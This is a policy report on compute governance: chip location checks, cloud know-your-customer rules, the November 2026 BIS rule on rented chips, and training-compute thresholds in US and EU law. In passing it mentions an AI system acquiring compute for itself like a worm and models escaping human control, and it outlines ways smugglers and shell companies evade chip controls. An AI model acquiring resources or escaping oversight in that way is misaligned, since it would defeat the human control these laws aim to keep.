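Nvidia can change or drop its requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version he introduced covered the high-performance AI chips on the US control list and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

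The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough if the Commerce Department accepted them.

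This flexibility has a good reason, since some secure data centres have no internet connection and could not respond to a server, but it could also make the bill fail. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could prepare. CSET also recommends letting companies choose their method at first, but only from methods that pass its four tests, and an audit announced long in advance would have trouble passing the security test. The law's strictness would therefore depend on the Commerce Department.

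The bill has brought together the same kinds of allies as earlier chip controls. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, campaigns for it. Dorsey, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, has also argued for it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, counted 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. The CAIS Action Fund bases its case mostly on the threat from foreign adversaries. It complains that Nvidia's chips have turned up in Chinese military systems, and stresses that companies, rather than the government, would prove where the chips are.

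The group has also answered Reber's objection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Officials could not use the act to demand a kill switch, though a chipmaker could still build one. The safety group is therefore backing a law that leaves out the on-chip enforcement that plans for halting dangerous training would eventually need.

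The chip industry opposed the bill, but its technical case against the bill has weakened. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a champion of the bill in the House, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

The bill is most likely to pass as part of the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always approves. In July 2026 members moved to add three measures on chip exports to the act, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate's Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In mid-November negotiators were still discussing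 the Chip Security Act. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for the defence act to restrict China's access to advanced American technology (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott endorsed a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In early December the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

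BIS could do part of this without Congress. For one type of export authorisation, it once required proof that chips had stayed in the intended country and listed timed replies as one acceptable form, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. That condition was dropped along with the AI Diffusion Rule, but CNAS has suggested attaching a similar one to ordinary licences.

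### Who can act on a chip's location

Tracking a chip does not give anyone the power to take it back or switch it off. Nvidia can stop supplying a customer whose chips have gone missing, and BIS can refuse the customer's next licence or blacklist the customer. These penalties affect later purchases, so they matter little to a front company set up for a single large order.

National-security officials and legislators decide what the tracking is for. The Chip Security Act aims to detect chips in "destinations of concern", and Nvidia's requirement applies only outside the United States. Neither covers chips that American laboratories use at home. Tee and Happel would use tracking more widely, against unauthorised development of advanced AI anywhere, but no pending rule has that purpose.

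Both schemes would send chip location data to BIS. Under Nvidia's, the data pass through the customer and a tool that Nvidia supplies, and BIS sees them when it conducts an audit. CSET's would put an independent operator between the customer and BIS. Neither scheme sends data to a body that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A list of chip locations would be useful to such a body, since the registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed would begin with one, but the body would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

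A smuggler can try to defeat location checks by disconnecting a chip, which raises an alarm, or by attacking its secret key, which takes skill and physical access. A Chinese developer can more simply rent time over the internet on chips in a foreign data centre, and those chips would pass every location check.

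## Customer checks and access limits at cloud providers

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export rules did not apply to rented chips. In January 2009 BIS advised companies that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS counted it as an export when hardware left the country or when someone abroad received software or controlled technology. A developer in Shenzhen who rents an H200 in Malaysia receives neither, because the developer sends code and data to the data centre and gets back only the results. Delivering the chip to Malaysia may require a licence, but under the 2009 opinion renting it out did not.

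Megaspeed and similar firms bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

### A scheme for checking cloud customers

A company that rents out a chip keeps more control over it than a company that sells one. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should use that control. Egan was then at Harvard's Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They pointed out that a seller can't take back a chip that has reached China, and that a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

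A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred Chinese users from accessing controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to rely on its own technology. They instead proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller verifies a client's identity and ultimate owner.

The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. A cloud company can work out a customer's total from its own invoices, because it bills by the chip-hour. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak and runs at 40% of that gets through 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a customer would reach the threshold after

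2 × 10²⁵ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 14 million chip-hours,

or 10,000 chips for 58 days. The provider would follow the running total and start its checks before the customer crossed the line. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, and better defences against misuse a reason to raise it.

A customer near the threshold would have to prove its identity and name its directors and its beneficial owners (anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it). The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a contract that grew too large for the stated project, and keep records of the customers it had supplied and those it had turned away.

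The provider would also report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern rival states. Examples are a place on the Entity List, managers with ties to a country of concern, and large flows of data to one. But any customer's request would also count as a warning sign if it was for far more computing power than developers were using for the best existing models.

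Finally, the government could order providers to refuse service. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the export rules, by requiring a licence to sell above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List. If the government later made safety standards compulsory, a provider could demand proof that a developer met them before it supplied the chips. This check would apply to American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tries to acquire computing power for itself, as a computer worm does. Such a system would find it harder to rent from a provider that deals only with verified legal entities.

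### The example of the banks

The scheme was modelled on banking rules. US banks must verify their customers, find out who really owns a company, look more closely at risky clients and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks met them. Reporting rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

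Bank customers also adapted, breaking up large sums to avoid the reports banks had to file on transactions above $10,000. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several shell companies or cloud providers. A provider may notice that two of its customers are really the same developer, but providers would have to share information to notice that a customer is also using a competitor. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this sharing.

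Checking customers would be a much smaller job for cloud providers than for banks, which deal with almost everyone. The checks would affect only a few customers of a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The difference in scale matters because banks' checks are expensive. One estimate put the cost of complying with financial crime rules at $40.7 billion for US institutions in 2022.

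Banks also have public institutions behind them that cloud providers lack. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, about four times the figure CNAS reported for all of BIS's export control enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them. A network of 166 national financial intelligence units shares leads. Without something similar for compute, a developer could avoid American checks by renting in a country that has none.

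### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer does, but it has a poor view of what the customer is computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a provider could learn without reading its customers' code or data.

Every cloud provider has billing records and some technical data on how its hardware is running. It also knows how many chips a customer ordered and how they are networked, both of which tend to differ between training and inference. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably develop ways to use such information to recognise a large training run and measure the compute it had consumed. Without the customer's code and data, they could not find out what a model was learning from or whether its developer had run a particular safety test. A provider might therefore notice that someone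 was training a very large model without being able to tell whether it was dangerous.

Some providers offer confidential computing, which protects trade secrets by making it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that with more research it could also let a customer prove one fact, such as having run a required test, while keeping everything else private.

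They list disguised workloads among the unsolved problems. The distinction between training and inference has also become less useful, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference. A provider that classified workloads by their patterns of use could mistake this kind of training for a chatbot with many users.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

With these limits in mind, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers would protect the models on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would store general information about who used how much compute, so investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer after an incident.

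As verifiers, cloud providers would confirm customers' identities and check what developers told regulators. If a laboratory reported a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its provider had billed it for enough chip-hours to perform three times as much, the provider could point out the discrepancy. The regulator would then not have to rely on the laboratory's word. As enforcers, providers would cut off a developer that lacked a required licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading from machine to machine.

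Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. An airline seldom has a stake in a passenger's journey, but in 2024 the most advanced AI research was taking place inside the largest cloud companies or at laboratories closely tied to them. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the rules to also cover a company's use of its own chips, so that an AI developer could not escape them by having no outside supplier. Even then, the company would be checking itself, with little commercial reason to be strict.

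### From the 2023 order to the Remote Access Security Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted part of the idea, but only for foreign customers. It told the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify these customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the rules to domestic customers at the frontier, so that it could also find and address safety risks arising in the United States.

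In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted service for particular customers or countries. The rule had not been finalized when Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. That did not remove the rule's whole legal basis, because the requirement to identify customers also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers.

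The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, so a cloud provider whose customer trained such a model and took it abroad might have helped to break the law. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers in that position were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was needed. BIS never enforced the control on weights and formally removed it in November 2026.

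The Remote Access Security Act would amend the law to extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled chip over a network, reversing the position BIS took in 2009. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued its own rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A statute would be harder to undo than a rule, which the government could suspend in exchange for something else it wants, as it did with the affiliates rule in 2025.

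### The rule of November 2026

The new rule runs to 132 pages and took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the agency act before inviting comments. Such rules are often for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent to certain customers, though it still does not treat renting itself as an export. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company now needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or to pass it on abroad, if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that gives those customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.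 BIS will review applications case by case.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate efforts not to find out. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any indirect Chinese ownership. A chip seller therefore has to ask a data centre who its tenants will be and who owns them. Egan and Heim proposed these identity checks, but here companies carry them out to comply with a licensing rule.

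The obligation continues after the sale. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H200s for local customers and later leases them all to a Chinese customer, the owner or operator of the data centre must get a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, adds that a company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made product, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

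The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Three linked sites that each provide 5 million TPP count as 15 million, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites.

Some data centres were already supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". While chips are scarce, losing access to the next generation of chips would be a serious penalty for a cloud company. BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". These assertions are a problem for operators who had relied on the 2009 opinion.

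BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This spares Chinese retailers and social media companies a good deal of paperwork, but the exemption may be hard to enforce because the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. A provider can measure how heavily the chips are used, but to learn what kind of model they are running, it may need access to code and data, which confidential computing is designed to prevent.

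A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. He can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, two posts that Marco Rubio held at the time. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export controls.

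The five-country requirement does not apply to chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. If Microsoft then rented more than 12 million TPP there to Tencent, it would need a licence under the first part of the rule. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage in the region and leaves more of the chips there with companies directly subject to US law.

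### What 12 million TPP can do

At a TPP of about 15,800 for an H200 and 36,000 for a B200, the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s, or 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

To find out how much training such a cluster could do, divide its TPP by the bit length of the operations. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, whichever chips provide it. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the total is

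7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast on these chips, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁴. The table shows how long the same cluster would need to reach several totals at 16 bits.

| Amount of training | Time at the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, above which MIRI's treaty would prohibit training | 39 days |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3 | 127 days |
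| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the US reporting threshold in the 2023 order | 10.6 years |

A Chinese company could thus repeat one of the best-known Chinese training runs of 2024 in about four months without its provider needing a licence. It could not train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in a useful amount of time. The limit is low enough to cover frontier training, but a cluster just below it could still do far more than the MIRI researchers consider safe.

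The November rule limits the computing power a customer can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counted the total a customer had used. A customer just below the November limit can therefore compute for years without triggering anything. If the compute needed for a given capability does fall by a factor of three each year, then a year from now the same 760 H200s will be able to do what takes nearly 2,300 today. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for this reason.

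Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exemption for small sales in BIS's January 2025 rule, which allowed up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one recipient. That is more than twice the new limit, but the two are only roughly comparable because the exemption covered chips sold outright, while the new limit covers access by companies from embargoed countries.

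The limit also looks strict beside American policy on sales to China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of January 2026, officials cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, about 130 times the number at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve them. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case. An official worried about what Chinese companies might train would have more reason to object to the sales, because Nvidia can't cut off a buyer's access to the chips as a data centre operator can cut off a tenant's.

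### The dispute over who wrote the rule

BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) for comment. But in its press release, BIS described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls in the Biden White House, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented. He concluded that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to, TechSpot reports.

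Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a similar account. He said that the Treasury and other agencies had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. Both men were critics of the department's record, so neither is a neutral witness. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finalising it and that the rule might help answer criticism. But the department could have finished the rule without wanting it, and BIS had little apparent reason to credit other agencies with the work unless they had insisted or it wanted to distance itself from the result.

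The politics of chip exports had also shifted that month. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive a few days before the rule appeared. Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia were attracting attention in Congress. Huang's departure removed one of the rule's most influential opponents when that helped its supporters, though none of this proves that his departure made the rule possible.

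The dispute suggests that BIS does not always decide what its own licences are for. In 2022, NSC officials designed the controls and BIS carried them out. In early 2026, the Commerce Department was approving sales to China under a policy that favoured exports. By November the NSC was directing policy again, this time with the Treasury. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run their scheme and build up its AI expertise. The safety of AI models would then have depended partly on a department whose priorities other parts of the government could override within a year.

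### Different purposes for the same checks

Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in the controls on China and to let the government know who was developing the most advanced AI, including in the United States. The November rule serves the first aim. BIS says it is concerned that companies from embargoed countries could rent enough computing power to train or run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms or disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

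| | Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Rule in force, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | American and foreign | Foreign | From China and other embargoed countries |
| What sets it off | Total FLOP, at about GPT-4's level | A foreign account, with a further report for training large models | Access to more than 12 million TPP at once |
| Main duty | Verify, keep records, report high-risk cases | Verify, report training | Obtain a licence for the chips |
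| Data centres | Those of American providers | Those of American providers and their resellers | Outside the United States |

Safety advocates share some of the fears BIS lists. A model that could design a biological weapon would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and a limit on rented chips may delay some of the developers who could build such a model. But the rule identifies dangerous projects by where a company is headquartered, while Egan and Heim's threshold would have identified them by size. Size is a crude measure of danger, but it applies equally to laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco.

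### Control over rented chips

A cloud provider can refuse a customer more quickly than anyone else in the supply chain, even in the middle of a training run. BIS can't switch off a tenant in Malaysia, but it can refuse a licence for the chips or threaten the data centre's future supplies, leaving the operator to decide whether the tenant is worth the risk. In November 2026, the Treasury and the NSC decided that the purpose of these refusals is to limit foreign rivals.

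The most useful information, how many chips a customer is using and for how long, stays with the provider. BIS receives licence applications and the reports on American-owned data centres in the five countries. Even under Egan and Heim's scheme, reports on high-risk customers would have gone to the Commerce Department, and an agency that tests models for dangerous behaviour would have had to ask for them. The 2026 rule creates no such scheme, so a safety agency has fewer reports to request.

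Chinese companies can still get around the rule in several ways. One is to rent just under the limit from many unconnected operators. To match 100,000 H200s, a company would need more than 130 separate data centres. Chips spread out this way would be nearly useless for a single large training run, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but they could serve users or run many small experiments. Another way is to rent through a shell company, a tactic that has also made it hard for FinCEN to enforce its rules.

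A Chinese company might also rent chips in the United States. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the country. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required American providers to identify such customers and report their large training runs. Renting in the United States also puts a company's work on machines that American courts and investigators can easily reach, which may deter companies with military ties more than ordinary developers.

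The limit does not apply to American laboratories, which can rent hundreds of times that much computing power from Microsoft or Amazon. The rule does not require either company to tell the government. Any duty to report a training run of that size falls on the laboratory, under separate laws.

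## Legal duties triggered by training compute

The November 2026 rule on rented chips depends on how much computing power a customer can use at one time. Other laws apply based on the total computation a developer uses to train a model. If the total passes a compute threshold, a number of FLOP written into the law, the developer takes on legal duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. These laws also cover American laboratories working in the United States, which export controls don't cover.

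### How to count a training run

During training, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or two FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Multiplying the six by the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D) gives the training compute (C):

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

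Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two most important legal thresholds for training compute are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the EU threshold, which is 38% of the US threshold. To reach the US threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

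The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to calculate training compute from chip-hours and chip speed. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the first method gives. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

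The formula overstates training compute when it is applied to all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The smaller number gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while the larger gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must include the computation used to generate private training data, even data it threw away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to another model (distillation). Every operation counts as one, whatever its bit length, whereas TPP multiplies by bit length. Switching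 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore bring the same chips to the threshold in about half the time.

### The laws compared

| | US executive order, 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
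| Who must act | Developers, and holders of very large computing clusters | Companies that offer the model in the EU | Developers | Developers of models built, deployed or operating in New York |
| Main duties | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Notify, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents | File disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
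| Who receives the information | Commerce Department | The Commission's AI Office | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | None in the order itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
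| Federal pre-emption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Proposed in Congress | Proposed in Congress |

RAND staff had contributed text to President Biden's order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order set a lower threshold for biological models because a narrow model could be dangerous after far less training. It also required anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size would contain about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision, and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

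California set its own duties for developers in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect three months later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ways this could happen include the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Biden's order had also listed evasion of human control among the dangers of the models it covered.

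New York first passed a stricter bill that also covered some models distilled from larger ones, so a developer could not avoid the law by releasing a smaller copy. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of a frontier model. They also dropped a test based on training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But they let the Department of Financial Services write further rules, so New York's requirements could become stricter than California's.

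The federal government may still override both states' laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

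A later Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give the federal government more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft's legal duty of care for AI companies and its federal power to block dangerous models. For safety advocates, a national power to stop a release might be worth losing SB 53. The House draft would offer them much less in return.

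### How the European threshold works

The EU threshold creates a presumption. A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore as posing "systemic risk". Its developer goes through these steps:

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks and explains the calculation. If it is below, the developer keeps monitoring the total.
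3. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. It can't escape by pointing to its safeguards, because safeguards are part of what the law requires.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The duties continue while it decides.

Companies budget for training and must reserve the chips before it starts, which makes early notice possible. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model's abilities or influence are great enough.

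Most companies that modify someone else's model avoid a developer's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that compute. The rule spares thousands of small firms paperwork, but the original developer remains the law's main target even when someone else has made the model dangerous.

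The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The amendment that postponed other parts of the Act left these duties on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

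### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the United States briefly restricted exports of AI models based on the compute used to train them. BIS created a control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, except to most recipients in 18 allied places if they stored the weights securely. Licence applications for other destinations would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule could also cover weights produced outside the United States if the developer had trained the model on controlled American chips.

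BIS exempted open weights, which anyone can download, because export law generally doesn't control published information. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the effective limit rose whenever a developer published a better open model. This makes sense for a government trying to protect a secret, since there is little point in guarding what a rival can already download. It makes much less sense as protection against misuse, because a laboratory would have needed permission to send its weights to one company in India but not to publish them for the whole world.

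BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091 and removed it in November 2026 with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, Morrison Foerster reports.

### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and the legal researcher Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. Compute suits the first task because developers can measure it cheaply, know it before training begins, and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Outsiders can also check it. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts nearly all small companies and universities.

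The case for a compute threshold depends on using it only as a filter. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold must do some tests and paperwork, but regulators need another way to find a dangerous model below it. The EU can designate such models, but California's SB 53 has no equivalent power. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definition of covered models each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

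Epoch AI has found some evidence that training compute correlates with ability. It used test scores to estimate the training compute of models whose true totals it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. But the relation is loose for individual models. DeepSeek-V2 used 10²⁴ FLOP, but its scores suggested 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch also compared only models of roughly similar efficiency, so its results understate how much the relation changes over several years.

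Better algorithms cause much of that shift. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 three years after its release with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. More models of any given ability would therefore fall below a fixed threshold each year.

### Why critics distrust the number

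Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and cited small models that outperformed much larger ones. Better data, further training and access to tools can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. She thought the thresholds then in law would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments kept them, she wanted the thresholds to be updated as the field changed and used alongside other measures of risk. Cohere builds models and had an interest in lighter rules, but her technical examples don't depend on that interest.

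Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supported her claim about small models. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fell below 10²⁵ FLOP. These are reasoning models, which improve through reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 was competitive with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests after about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train smaller models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed o1-mini on several tests after only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, including the original training by Alibaba.

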